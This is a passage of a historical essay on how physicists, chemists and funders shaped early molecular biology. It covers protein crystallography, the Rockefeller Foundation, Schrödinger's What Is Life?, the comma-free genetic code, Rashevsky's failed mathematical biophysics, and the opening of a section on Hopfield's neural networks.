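When X-rays pass through a crystal, its regularly spaced atoms scatter them. The scattered waves reinforce one another in certain directions and leave a pattern of spots on film. Just before the First World War, the physicists William Bragg and his son Lawrence showed how to work back from the spots to the positions of the atoms in simple crystals such as table salt. Proteins are far harder to work out this way because each is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often hundreds of them, folded into a compact shape with thousands of atoms.

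William Astbury, a physicist, was 30 when he went to Leeds in 1928 to study wool for the textile industry. He proposed a structure for keratin, the protein of wool, horn and nails, that explained why wool stretches, and Olby credits Astbury's laboratory with the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids. J. D. Bernal, an established crystallographer in his early thirties, began studying protein crystals in Cambridge. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Prof. Dr. John Cowdery Kendrew* names Dorothy Hodgkin and Max Perutz as Bernal's partners in the earliest studies. Perutz, a chemist from Vienna, was only 22 when he arrived in 1936 as a graduate student. He chose to study hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

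Solving the structure of hemoglobin took Perutz 23 years. The film records the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase, meaning where its crests fall relative to those of the other waves, and crystallographers need both to add the waves together. With a small molecule, they could guess a structure and check whether it would produce the observed spots, but a protein had far too many possible structures. In 1953 Perutz found that he could attach mercury atoms to hemoglobin and photograph the crystal again. The heavy atoms changed the strength of each spot by an amount that depended on the phase, so he could work out the phases by comparing the photographs. He could persist partly because Lawrence Bragg, who became head of Cambridge's physics laboratory in 1938 at the age of 48, found him money and defended the work. Bragg had won a Nobel Prize at 25 and could risk backing a project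 that might fail.

John Kendrew had studied chemistry and spent much of the war working on radar (Linda Hall Library, *John Kendrew*, 2025). He was in his late twenties when he joined Perutz. In his Nobel lecture, Kendrew recalled looking for a protein that nobody else was examining with X-rays. He chose myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. It is a single chain of about 150 amino acids, a quarter the size of hemoglobin and closely related to it. Kendrew had worked out its rough shape by 1958, a year before Perutz did the same for hemoglobin. Like Delbrück with phage, he had looked for the simplest system that still did something biologically interesting.

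The crystallographers also made an embarrassing mistake in 1950, when Bragg, Kendrew and Perutz published a list of ways a protein chain might coil, all of them wrong. They had let the chain twist at the bonds between amino acids, which chemists knew to be rigid, and had assumed that each turn must contain a whole number of amino acids. The American chemist Linus Pauling had worse photographs of proteins than the Cambridge physicists, but he knew more chemistry, including that these bonds were rigid. The next year he published the correct coil, the alpha helix, which has about 3.6 amino acids per turn. Pauling too had moved in from another field as a senior researcher. He was already a full professor at Caltech when he began to study hemoglobin in his mid-thirties, and the National Academy of Sciences' *Linus Carl Pauling* counts him among the founders of molecular biology.

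John Randall, a physics professor who had helped invent the device that generates microwaves for radar, set up a biophysics unit at King's College London in his early forties. He hired Maurice Wilkins, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and turned to biology at about 29, and Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist who arrived at 30, already known for her X-ray studies of coal. Watson and Crick got the helix's main dimensions from Franklin's photographs of DNA. They also used Pauling's method of building models and a regularity that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found in the proportions of DNA's four bases.

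Someone else would probably have found the double helix within a few years. Pauling had just published an incorrect three-stranded structure, and Franklin was close to the right one. But all the likely discoverers depended on X-ray photographs, so the method was harder to replace than any of the people. Olby adds that biochemists supplied just as many of the techniques, including the chromatography that Chargaff used to separate the bases.

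### Money: Warren Weaver and the Rockefeller Foundation

Warren Weaver was a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin who took charge of natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932, aged 37. Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, describes him as a conservative in physics who doubted that quantum mechanics would last and believed that the future of the physical sciences lay in their application to biology. Weaver did no biological research himself, but he chose which researchers to fund through his experimental biology program, which the Rockefeller Archive Center dates from 1933 to 1951.

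The Rockefeller charities had previously paid mostly for buildings and endowments at a few strong universities, which then chose what to study. Weaver preferred what he called project grants, which went to named scientists for a particular piece of work, often a collaboration in which a physicist or chemist applied a new technique to a biologist's problem. The grants averaged about $6,700 a year and usually lasted three years. At first he relied on outside committees to choose the scientists. As he gained confidence, he and his staff searched for candidates themselves, consulted scientists whose judgment they trusted, and sometimes discreetly influenced the research plans. By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics.

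The grants paid for instruments and people who could use them. The chemist Harold Urey worked with Columbia biologists on heavy water as a tracer. Bohr, George von Hevesy and the physiologist August Krogh followed radioactive atoms through living bodies. Theodor Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge, which spins molecules so fast that they settle according to size. Weaver also supported Astbury and Pauling, and he funded the geneticist George Beadle's work that led to the idea that each gene controls one enzyme. The older leaders of American biochemistry got very little of the money.

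The foundation's trustees asked for outside opinions in 1934. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, feared that scientists would pursue whatever was funded instead of what they were curious about. He found it anomalous to have "mathematicians and physicists dominating in a wide way research in biology and medicine". David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, favored funding good projects but doubted that large spending would bring quick solutions. He expected results to accumulate slowly over decades and probably prove profoundly important, which is roughly what happened.

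Weaver had promised more than that. In early 1934 he asked the trustees whether science could learn to breed "superior men", bring sex under rational control and cure disorders of the glands. His original plan also included the earth sciences. The Depression forced him to drop most of the plan, and in 1937 the foundation's president moved hormones, nutrition and sex research to the medical division. That left the biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology for which historians remember him. Kohler thinks the lack of money helped by removing distractions, so some of what looks like Weaver's foresight resulted from cuts that other people made.

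According to *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 went to scientists whom the foundation had supported, on average more than 19 years before the prize. This often-repeated figure suggests that Weaver chose very well, and the 19 years are impressive because he could not have been following the Nobel committee. But the figure covers only prizewinners, so it leaves out everyone he funded whose work came to nothing.

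Dorothy Wrinch was one of Weaver's less successful choices. An Oxford mathematician in her early forties, she proposed that protein chains fold into closed cages of hexagonal rings. The theory was elegant, and one of its cages had 288 amino acids, which matched chemists' estimates for some proteins at the time. In 1936 Weaver named her among the best evidence that his program was changing biology. Three years later Pauling and a colleague showed that the cages would be chemically unstable. Because Weaver was also funding Pauling, the program could recover from having backed a wrong theory.

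The foundation did little to help newcomers make a career. Weaver observed in 1938 that biophysics was "still for the most part an orphan subject", and that able young physicists hesitated to enter it because they had little chance of a permanent job. The foundation was unwilling to take on the professorships, laboratories and training needed to build the field.

### Prestige: Schrödinger's book

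Erwin Schrödinger was 55 and had shared the 1933 Nobel Prize in Physics when he gave the public lectures that became *What Is Life?*. According to PBS's *Before Watson and Crick*, he left Berlin in 1933 because of the persecution of the Jews and settled in Dublin in 1940. *Happy birthday Max Delbrück* (2016) recounts that two years later he came across the 1935 paper on the gene by Timoféeff-Ressovsky, Zimmer and Delbrück. He lectured on it in 1943, published the book in 1944 and then returned to physics.

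Schrödinger opens the book by asking how genes can be so stable. Physical laws about large objects are reliable because they average over enormous numbers of atoms. A gene is so small that the random motion of its atoms should disturb it, yet the Habsburg family's protruding lip persisted for centuries at body temperature. Schrödinger answered with Delbrück's theory that a gene is an unusually stable molecule. He called the chromosome an "aperiodic crystal", as stable as an ordinary crystal but without its repetition, so that the order of its parts could hold a message. Such a message needs few kinds of symbol. In Morse code, dots and dashes in groups of up to four give 30 different signs.

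In *What Is Life?*, Schrödinger also suggested that living matter would involve undiscovered "other laws of physics". Gunther Stent, who came to phage from physical chemistry, thought this was what had really attracted physicists. In the essay *Waiting for the Paradox* (1966), Stent compared the book's effect to that of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the novel that turned many Americans against slavery. By 1961, Stent wrote, biologists had explained how phage reproduces and had found no new laws of physics.

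Later scientists criticized the book's science. Perutz (1987), in *Physics and the riddle of life*, acknowledged that it had drawn several of the brightest physicists into molecular biology, but thought its chief merit was to rescue the 1935 paper from obscurity. He concluded that the true parts of the book were not original, and that most of the original parts were known to be false when Schrödinger wrote it. Sydney Brenner, a leading molecular biologist whose remarks appear in a bibliographical entry on *What is life?*, objected to the claim that chromosomes contain both the plan of the organism and the means to carry it out, calling it "Schrödinger's fundamental error". A chromosome specifies the cell's machinery, but a cell must already have working machinery to read it. Stent noted that Schrödinger's knowledge of genetics was several years out of date. Schrödinger had missed the work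 connecting genes to enzymes and did not know that Delbrück, whose model he was praising, had been working on phage for about five years.

The book sold about 100,000 copies anyway. The Nobel Prize's *Perspectives* reports that Watson, Crick and Wilkins all credited Schrödinger with awakening their interest in DNA. The historian Daniel Kevles quotes the French biologist François Jacob, who remembered young physicists disgusted by the atomic bomb and looking for something else to do. Jacob said it gave them "a certain legitimacy" when Schrödinger, a founder of quantum mechanics, asked what life was.

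These are the memories of people who succeeded, and they may have tidied them. Olby reports the historian Edward Yoxen's finding that the first readers took Schrödinger's book to be mainly about whether life obeys the second law of thermodynamics, the tendency of things to become disordered. The passage on a hereditary code was brief, and became famous only after biologists had found such a code. Olby also thinks that only Delbrück and Stent, of all the molecular biologists, were really hoping for a paradox. Stent supposed that professional biologists took no notice of the book, but Watson read it as a 17-year-old biology student at Chicago. Schrödinger most likely helped some young people decide on a problem they might have come to anyway. His authority mattered more than his arguments, and a less famous physicist with better biology would have had fewer readers.

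### Theory: Szilard, Crick and Gamow

Szilard, who took up phage at 49, contributed a theoretical idea as well as the chemostat. Jacques Monod and Jacob, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, were studying how bacteria begin to make an enzyme when they meet the sugar it digests. Szilard suggested on a visit that a repressor might hold the enzyme's gene off until the sugar disables the repressor. The obvious explanation had been that the sugar switches the gene on. Monod acknowledged Szilard's suggestion in his Nobel lecture. It was useful because Monod and Jacob had the bacterial mutants to test it.

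Francis Crick had a physics degree and had spent the war designing naval mines. He turned to biology in 1947, at 31, with no doctorate and little reputation, and spent years learning crystallography and biochemistry. In a 1957 lecture he set out principles that organized the field for the next decade, including the sequence hypothesis, that the order of bases in a gene determines the order of amino acids in a protein. He was hardly an outsider by the time he became the most influential theorist in biology.

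George Gamow was much more clearly a senior researcher from another field. A Russian-born physicist who had explained a form of radioactivity and helped develop the Big Bang theory, he was a 49-year-old professor in Washington when he read about the double helix in 1953. He wrote to Watson and Crick to ask what rule turns a sequence of DNA's four bases (A, C, G and T) into a sequence of the about twenty kinds of amino acid found in proteins. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957*, the term "genetic code" had no meaning before the double helix.

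Gamow's own answer was that amino acids fitted into diamond-shaped holes between the bases of DNA. Two of the four bases around a hole form a complementary pair, and there are two kinds of pair. The other two bases can be chosen in ten ways if their order does not matter. That makes 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of hole, one for each amino acid.

The scheme failed because it ruled out too many pairs of neighboring amino acids. Neighboring holes share bases, so two neighboring amino acids would depend on a run of only four bases. There are 4⁴ = 256 such runs but 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs of amino acids, so at least 144 pairs could never occur. Crick, Griffith and Orgel observed in *Comma-less Codes* (1956) that chemists had by then sequenced parts of enough proteins to see few if any such restrictions.

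Gamow also founded the RNA Tie Club, a group of twenty scientists, one for each amino acid, who sent each other typed notes about ideas too uncertain to publish. RNA is a relative of DNA that carries copies of genes to the places where cells make proteins, and it has the base U where DNA has T. In a note of January 1955, Crick argued that amino acids could not fit the bases directly and predicted that a set of small adaptor molecules connected them. The biochemists Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik found these adaptors, which biologists now call transfer RNA, in Boston without having seen Crick's note, so the discovery did not depend on his prediction.

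### A code without commas

If each base stood for one amino acid, there would be only 4 words, and pairs of bases would give 16, which is still too few for the 20 amino acids. Three bases give 64, which is too many, and the cell also needs some way to start reading at the right base. Someone who reads THECATATE in threes from the first letter gets THE CAT ATE, but someone who starts from the second letter gets HEC ATA, which is nonsense.

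Crick worked on this with John Griffith and Leslie Orgel, both theoretical chemists in their late twenties. They thought the cell might either start at one end and count off in threes, or use a code in which only the correct reading makes sense. They had no evidence for either and pursued the second idea, a self-punctuating code.

In a comma-free code, some triplets are words and the rest mean nothing. When two words are adjacent, neither of the triplets that straddle the join may be a word. If xyz and uvw are words (possibly the same word), then yzu and zuv are not. Amino acids can follow one another in any order, so this rule must hold for every pair of words. How many words can such a code have?

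- **Triplets of one repeated base.** If AAA were a word, the message AAAAAA would contain AAA in the wrong places as well as the right ones. AAA, CCC, GGG and UUU are therefore all excluded, which leaves 60 triplets.
- **The other triplets.** Moving the first letter to the end sorts them into groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. If ACG is a word, then ACGACG contains CGA and GAC out of place, so neither of those can be one. Each group can supply at most one word.

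The maximum is therefore

(64 − 4)/3 = 20.

This only shows that a code cannot have more than 20 words. For two-letter words, the same reasoning gives a limit of (16 − 4)/2 = 6, but the best possible code has 5. For three-letter words, Crick and colleagues found codes that reach the limit. With the bases in alphabetical order (A, C, G, U), one such code consists of every triplet whose second base comes later than its first and whose third comes no later than its second. There are 2 such triplets with C in the middle, 6 with G and 12 with U, which makes 20.

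It works because in every word the second letter comes later in the alphabet than the first, and the third does not come later than the second. A triplet that starts on the second letter of a word breaks the first rule, because its first two letters are that word's second and third. A triplet that starts on the third letter breaks the second rule, because its last two letters are the first two of the next word. So no misplaced triplet can be a word.

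The argument seemed to explain why life uses twenty amino acids, and it needed almost no chemistry. The Wellcome Collection records that forty copies of the note went out in May 1956, and the published version followed in 1957. Crick and colleagues said cautiously that the argument might conceivably have some biological importance, "but in any case it makes a nice problem". They took their epigraph from Francis Bacon, who had warned that "the subtlety of nature is greater many times than the subtlety of argument".

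An experiment in 1961 disproved the comma-free code. Marshall Nirenberg, a 34-year-old biochemist at the National Institutes of Health near Washington, and Heinrich Matthaei, a postdoctoral visitor, broke open *E. coli* and kept the parts that make protein. They added an artificial RNA made only of U and tested which amino acids the mixture would build into a chain. It built a chain of phenylalanine alone. Bioinformatics Home's *Deciphering the genetic code* calls this the first word in the dictionary of life, and the comma-free code excluded it. The first step of the proof rules out words of one repeated letter, whatever their length, so nobody could save the theory by supposing that words had four or five bases.

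Later that year Crick, Brenner and two colleagues used phage mutants to show that cells start at a fixed point and read the bases in threes. The 1956 note had put this possibility aside. Biochemists then worked out the rest of the code. Of the 64 triplets, 61 stand for amino acids and 3 mark the end of a protein, and the number of triplets per amino acid ranges from one to six. Crick (1968) proposed that early life used only a few amino acids but most of the triplets, added more amino acids where they gave an advantage, and eventually could not change the code any further. On this account, the code has twenty amino acids because of historical accident, so the number could not have been derived mathematically.

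The theorists had put too much weight on getting the right number. Gamow's holes and the comma-free code were incompatible, yet both gave 20. Anyone who knows the answer in advance can try assumptions until some produce it, so matching a single known number is weak evidence. The comma-free code also made a new prediction, that a run of identical bases codes for no amino acid. This was false, and it would have given anyone who believed the theory a reason not to try Nirenberg and Matthaei's experiment.

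Asking the question was more useful than the answers. Watson and Crick compiled the list of twenty amino acids from a confused biochemical literature when they took up the problem. The theorists also established that at least three bases were probably needed to specify an amino acid, and that the words could not overlap in the way Gamow had thought. Above all, they treated the code as something they could study before knowing the chemistry of protein synthesis. Biochemists had been less interested. According to Olby, most thought that enzymes assembled proteins without a template, and two warned in 1953 against clothing the "abstract idea" of the gene in a coat of nucleic acid.

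So when the result with U arrived, people immediately understood what it meant and what to try next. But Nirenberg did not belong to the club, and his method came from biochemists' efforts to make protein outside the cell. The biochemists would probably have found the code at about the same time if Gamow had never written his letter, though they might have taken longer to realize that it was a code. Gamow changed which problems people worked on. He and the others brought a mathematician's standard of rigor, which did not help them decide whether their assumptions were true.

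### The historians' dispute

Scientists began writing the history of molecular biology while they were still working in the field. In 1966 the phage researchers published a volume of essays for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday, *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, with an introductory essay by Stent. Three years later the historian Donald Fleming wrote an account in which émigré physicists, chiefly Schrödinger, Delbrück and Szilard, played the leading part.

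They were important, but their role looks smaller when the founders are counted by training. Of the eleven founders Olby lists, Crick, Delbrück and Wilkins had trained as physicists, and Astbury, Franklin and Pauling in both physics and chemistry. Perutz had trained in chemistry, Luria in medicine, and Jacob, Monod and Watson in biology. Olby adds that the only physicists who had a major influence were those who immersed themselves in biology. Crick and Delbrück fit this description well, but Szilard fits it less well, since one remark he made in Paris probably mattered more than most of his experiments.

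Kendrew (1967), in *How molecular biology started*, reviewed the phage volume and objected that Stent had told only half the story. He argued that molecular biology had a second root in the British school that studied the structure of molecules. The discovery of the double helix in 1953 supports him. Watson came from the phage group and Crick from the structural school, and their model answered both groups' questions because the shape of DNA suggested how it copies itself. But Kendrew's account was also incomplete. Avery, Chargaff and Zamecnik belonged to neither school, and neither did Nirenberg, so the two roots don't explain his 1961 work on the genetic code.

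From the 1980s, historians asked why the physicists' version had been so persuasive. Pnina Abir-Am argued that physicists, with their high status and expensive instruments, had behaved like an imperial power in biology. She also studied the commemorative volumes that molecular biologists had produced, of which there were at least four by 1979, for Delbrück, Pauling, André Lwoff and Monod. Each presented its hero as an ancestor of the field. In *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology*, Keller (1990) made the related argument that biology had borrowed social authority from physics along with ideas and techniques.

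The ages of the newcomers give this view some support. Apart from Pauling, the people who solved the main structures had mostly changed fields before they were 35 and had little prestige to lend. Bragg, Randall and Schrödinger were already famous, and they contributed mainly laboratories, protection and publicity. The quarrel over money also supports this view. In 1968 a British working group under Kendrew called for more funding and new centers for molecular biology. Biochemists were outraged, and one described molecular biologists as "biochemists practising without a licence". Abir-Am, in *The politics of macromolecules*, sees such disputes as contests over who had the authority to speak for a scientific revolution. Still, authority cannot explain why the double helix was right and the comma-free code wrong, since Crick put his name to both. Olby also rejects the idea that the physicists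 brought instruments without learning to think biologically.

In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), Lily Kay argued that the Rockefeller Foundation had supported molecular biology as part of a plan for the scientific control of human behavior, and that this had influenced which problems scientists chose. Weaver's 1934 appeal to the trustees, which expressed a hope of breeding better people, is strong evidence of how he sold the program. It is weaker evidence about the research, because in 1937 he gave up the parts closest to human behavior, to his relief, and afterwards asked for more organic chemistry.

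Abir-Am doubted that the foundation had been central at all. According to García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, Abir-Am held that it hastened the use of molecular methods throughout the life sciences but did not directly bring about the molecular biology of the 1960s. García Deister extends the argument to Jacob and Monod's work on how genes are switched on and off. This seems about right for the ideas, but the foundation mattered more for the centrifuges, isotopes and X-ray laboratories, since few other patrons in the 1930s would have paid for them.

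## Nicolas Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics: a migration that failed

Nicolas Rashevsky (1899–1972) was a Ukrainian-born theoretical physicist who tried to build a mathematical theory of living things like the one physicists had for matter. He called it mathematical biophysics. Like Delbrück, he became interested in biology in his twenties and went to an American university in his early thirties on Rockefeller money. Delbrück's phage research spread around the world, but few biologists ever used Rashevsky's equations.

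### A cell as a drop of liquid

Rashevsky took his doctorate in Kiev in 1919, left after the revolution, and reached the United States in 1924. Abraham (2004), in *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics*, describes him as a physicist who had published on relativity, magnetism and quantum mechanics without making much of a mark in any of them. At the Westinghouse company in Pittsburgh he studied colloids, liquids that hold tiny particles or droplets of another substance. Droplets that grow past a certain size split in two, and he wondered whether cells divided the same way. His student Robert Rosen later told how Rashevsky put this idea to a biologist at a party, and the biologist replied that nobody knew how cells divided and nobody could know, because this was biology.

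Rashevsky took this as a challenge. He imagined a round drop of liquid A inside another liquid. A food substance C diffuses into the drop, where a reaction turns it into more A. Let r be the radius of the drop, n₀ the concentration of C outside and n the concentration inside. C enters through the surface, so the amount that enters each second is

4πr²h(n₀ − n)

where h measures how easily C gets in. The reaction goes on throughout the drop, so the amount of C it uses each second is

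(4/3)πr³qn

where q measures the speed of the reaction. When supply and use balance, the two expressions are equal, which gives

n = n₀ / (1 + qr/3h).

The concentration of food inside therefore falls as the drop grows, because its volume increases faster than its surface.

Surface tension pulls a drop into a sphere, the shape with the least surface for its volume. Two equal drops have about 26% more surface than one drop of the same total volume, so surface tension alone would never divide a drop. Rashevsky assumed that other forces, such as attraction and repulsion between molecules, could favor division. A simplified calculation shows why this leads to a critical size. Splitting a drop of radius r and surface tension σ adds 0.26 × 4πr²σ of surface energy. If the other forces release an energy ε per unit of volume, they release (4/3)πr³ε in all, which exceeds the added surface energy once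 r is greater than about 0.78σ/ε.

Rashevsky's own equations covered more general cases. In 1936, for example, he took a drop that was not quite round and worked out when the distortion would disappear and when it would grow until the drop divided.

### What the biologists objected to

Physiologists were used to comparing a cell to a drop, as Ralph Lillie of the University of Chicago had already done. But Lillie, a physiologist himself, also asked what such a cell should do in an experiment. He put sea urchin eggs at different stages into diluted seawater and recorded what proportion burst. Rashevsky took his facts from other people's publications, and Abraham notes that Rashevsky's papers on cell division discuss no particular cells. His drop also had no chromosomes, although distributing them is a large part of cell division.

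Rashevsky presented this work at a symposium on growth at Cold Spring Harbor in July 1934. The geneticist Charles Davenport objected that most cells are not spheres, so explaining spherical ones did not help much in general. Lamm's *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders* quotes some "axioms" that E. B. Wilson offered at the same meeting. The first was that "science need not be mathematical", and the second was that a subject is not necessarily scientific just because it is mathematical. But Wilson also spoke favorably of attempts at "fundamental rational analysis", so he had not ruled out work like Rashevsky's.

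Rashevsky replied in print the next year that a theorist must begin with over-simplified cases, even if they have "no counterpart in reality", and add the complications later. He argued that anyone who started from real cells would fail. In 1936 he went further and wrote that the interest of his science lay partly in its "internal logical consistency and beauty".

Rashevsky was right that theorists have to simplify. The mathematician Vito Volterra, who began studying animal populations in his mid-sixties, assumed that predators eat only one kind of prey and meet it the way molecules collide in a gas. J. B. S. Haldane, who helped create the mathematical theory of evolution, began with random mating and generations that never interbreed. But their equations predicted something a naturalist could look for, and Volterra rejected models that no one could check against data.

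Rashevsky's theory of nerves makes a closer comparison. In 1933 he proposed that a nerve fires when the ratio of an exciting substance to an inhibiting one passes a threshold. The physiologist A. V. Hill published a similar theory in 1936. Bernard Katz, another physiologist, compared the two and found little fundamental difference, except that Hill had added an "extensive experimental study of its predictions". When Rashevsky spoke about nerves at Cold Spring Harbor in 1936, Harry Grundfest pointed out that one of his constants would vary with the type of stimulus and the experimental setup.

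Kjeldsen and Blomhøj (2013), in *Developing Students' Reflections about the Function and Status of Mathematical Modeling*, treat the dispute over cell division as a clash between scientific cultures that valued models differently. That reading is fair to Rashevsky, who never promised predictions. But he defended his method by pointing to the success of theoretical physics, and he borrowed its mathematics without adopting physicists' practice of judging theories by their predictions.

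### A department, a journal and a long decline

Westinghouse laid Rashevsky off in March 1934. Lillie, the geneticist Sewall Wright and several other Chicago researchers helped bring him to their university that April, on a one-year Rockefeller fellowship. Warren Weaver, who ran the foundation's science program, asked for opinions of Rashevsky's work. W. J. V. Osterhout of the Rockefeller Institute answered that Rashevsky was "so ignorant of biology that he falls into frequent error". Osterhout still favored supporting him, provided Rashevsky worked with a competent biologist and learned to criticize his own imagination.

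Two years later Weaver sent some of the papers to Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang, a Danish biochemist who used mathematics himself. Linderstrøm-Lang noticed that Rashevsky often had several ways to continue. Sometimes he used experiments to choose between them, but more and more often he took the mathematically simplest one. Linderstrøm-Lang also found one of the forces in the drop vague and the mathematics "not very elegant". Rashevsky admitted some weaknesses but said he could not entirely agree.

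At Chicago, Rashevsky began in the psychology department and then moved to physiology, whose chairman, Anton Carlson, was a strict experimentalist. In a story told by Jack Cowan, who later succeeded Rashevsky, Carlson walked into Rashevsky's office, saw only a desk, a chair and a man with a pencil, and asked where his apparatus was. Rashevsky replied, "What apparatus? I am a mathematical biologist," and Carlson sent him back to psychology.

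He was better at building institutions. His weekly seminar drew physicists, mathematicians, physiologists and psychologists. When the editor of the journal *Growth* told him that very few subscribers would appreciate his group's papers, he founded the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics* in 1939 and edited it himself. *The dawn of mathematical biology* (2015) credits the journal with launching new careers and holding the school together. His former student Alvin Weinberg pointed out that Rashevsky's own papers in it did not get the review an established journal would have required. By 1947 he was a full professor and chairman of an independent Committee on Mathematical Biology.

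Meanwhile he took on more subjects, including cancer, the flight of birds, the locomotion of snakes, visual beauty and the sizes of cities. Shmailov (2016), in *Intellectual Pursuits of Nicolas Rashevsky*, counts more than 500 articles and seven books. Weinberg thought Rashevsky worked on so many subjects that he could hardly take any model as far as a decisive test.

Support for the committee weakened in several stages:

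- **1948–1951.** Weaver reported that the university had become more careful about letting Rashevsky take on young people. The foundation gave a last $7,500, on condition that he raise the same amount elsewhere, and then told him not to expect more. Weaver was not hostile. He guessed that of 20 well-informed scientists, five would have no use for the work and 15 would want someone to support it, though only five with great confidence.
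- **1953–1956.** A new chancellor made deep cuts across the university. Rosen recalled that congressional investigators had accused members of the committee of Communist sympathies, and that Rashevsky refused to get rid of them. His supporters calculated that his staff fell from seven full-time members and one part-time member to three. Eight scholars protested in *Science*, among them a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist.
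- **1964.** The committee had grown again when the university refused to appoint the successor Rashevsky had chosen, and he resigned seven months before he was due to retire.

The dean who refused was the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In 2003 he wrote in The New York Review of Books that Rashevsky's school had left "no lasting trace", but warned readers that he was not an impartial observer.

The politics of the 1950s explain the sudden cuts, but Weaver had already withdrawn. Keller (2002), in *Making Sense of Life*, suggests that the discovery of the double helix in 1953 probably caused the collapse. The discovery can't have helped, since it gave biologists a far more exciting way to use physics, but the university had doubts at least five years earlier.

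### The McCulloch–Pitts neuron

The most influential paper to come out of Rashevsky's circle was *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, which the *Bulletin* published in 1943. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist in his mid-forties, wrote it with Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician of about twenty who had joined Rashevsky's group.

In their model, time passes in steps, and at each step a neuron either fires or does not. It fires if, at the previous step, the number of its excitatory inputs that fired reached a fixed threshold and none of its inhibitory inputs fired. A neuron with two excitatory inputs, A and B, and a threshold of 1 computes "A or B". With a threshold of 2, it computes "A and B". If B is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, it computes "A and not B". Networks of such neurons can compute very complicated logical statements.

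McCulloch and Pitts applied this to an illusion. A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin very briefly, but cold if it stays there. In their network, the neuron for cold fires only if the cold receptor has fired at two steps in a row. The neuron for heat fires if the cold receptor fired at one step but not at the next.

Real neurons are much more complicated, so the model was open to the same complaint as Rashevsky's drop. Lamm reports that McCulloch conceded that it showed what networks could compute but not how the nervous system achieved any particular result. Rashevsky's drop had little use unless cells really divided like drops, but what the model's networks can compute is an interesting question even if no brain works that way. The mathematician John von Neumann soon used the same kind of idealization to study self-reproducing machines.

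McCulloch thanked Rashevsky in 1964 for giving the scientific world "a place to publish the mathematics necessary for biology". Abraham argued in *(Physio)logical Circuits* (2002) that the model had institutional as well as intellectual origins, and Rashevsky's seminar and journal were among them. The journal could probably have been replaced. *Philosophy of Science* published a paper on feedback and purpose by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues in January 1943, so this kind of work had at least one other outlet. The seminar may have been harder to replace, since few other places would have taken in a young logician interested in nerves.

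### How mathematical biology recovered

Shmailov objects to calling Rashevsky simply a failure, because he was the first to attempt a mathematical program for the whole of biology, and others later made the field a success. In 1961, 102 people attended a conference on how to train people in the field, sponsored by the National Institutes of Health and the Air Force. Rashevsky's journal still exists as the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*. In 2004 Abraham counted more than 30 centers for mathematical biology in four countries, though she found that some people in the field were quick to distance themselves from Rashevsky.

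The field's best-known successes came from theorists who stayed close to measurements. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, based on currents they had measured in the giant nerve fibers of squid. In *Biophysics and systems biology*, Noble, who applied their ideas to the heart, calls them the founders of cellular biophysics. Mathematics also worked well for cell division. In *Models in biology*, Tyson and Novák (2015) describe starting with simple models of the proteins that control it and gradually adding detail. The mature models made surprising predictions, which experiments later confirmed. Rashevsky had also recommended starting with simple models and adding detail later, but Tyson and Novák were simplifying a mechanism that experimenters had already begun to uncover.

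### Rashevsky and Delbrück compared

Delbrück shared some of the traits that critics held against Rashevsky. Both men looked for the simplest possible case, hoped to find fundamental laws of life, and knew little biology when they started. These traits alone cannot explain why Delbrück succeeded and Rashevsky did not.

Rashevsky's lack of contact with experiment is the best-supported explanation for his failure, because his contemporaries cited it and acted on it. Carlson removed him from the physiology department for doing no experiments, and Hill's very similar theory of nerves came with the tests that Rashevsky's lacked. Delbrück, by contrast, plated and counted phages himself. He had also used mathematics in the fluctuation test to settle a question bacteriologists were already arguing about.

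The evidence that having a biologist as a partner helps is nearly as good. Delbrück had Ellis, Luria and Hershey. Osterhout had said that success required such a partner, and Rashevsky had a colleague at his own university, Lillie, who had already tested the idea of the cell as a drop. Nothing suggests that the two ever ran an experiment together. It also seems significant that the best paper in Rashevsky's journal had a neurophysiologist as an author. Still, Abraham is unsure whether more time with experimental biology would have changed Rashevsky's work much, and a partner might not have changed his mind about what theories were for.

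Rashevsky's choice of system is a plausible cause of the failure, but it is harder to separate from the other causes. Delbrück could get numbers from phage by the next day. Rashevsky's ideal cell existed only on paper, so nobody could prove him wrong by experimenting on it. But he could have used sea urchin eggs, as Lillie did, and he lacked a good system mainly because he did not think he needed one.

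Who judged the work probably mattered too. Luria and Hershey could repeat Delbrück's experiments on the same seven viruses. Rashevsky could accept his own papers in his journal, the *Bulletin*. But he was already brushing off criticism in 1935, four years before the journal existed, so it at most protected a habit he already had. And although Delbrück had plenty of experiments, colleagues and critics when he took up the fungus *Phycomyces* in the 1950s, he never found out how it responds to light.

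## Statistical physicists in neural networks and neuroscience

In 1982, the American physicist John Hopfield published a five-page paper on how a network of simple units could store memories. He was 48, was established in the physics of solids, and had won a major physics prize in 1969. He had also worked on how cells avoid molecular errors, so he was not a complete newcomer to biology. The paper drew many other physicists into the theory of neural networks, which are systems of connected units loosely modeled on nerve cells. Most of these physicists came from statistical physics, the study of how large numbers of interacting parts, such as the atoms of a magnet, behave together.

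### Memory as a low-energy state

People can often recall something from a fragment of it, whereas a computer normally looks up a stored item by its address. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, illustrated this kind of recall with a reference to a 1941 paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should produce the whole reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and even from the misspelling "Vannier".

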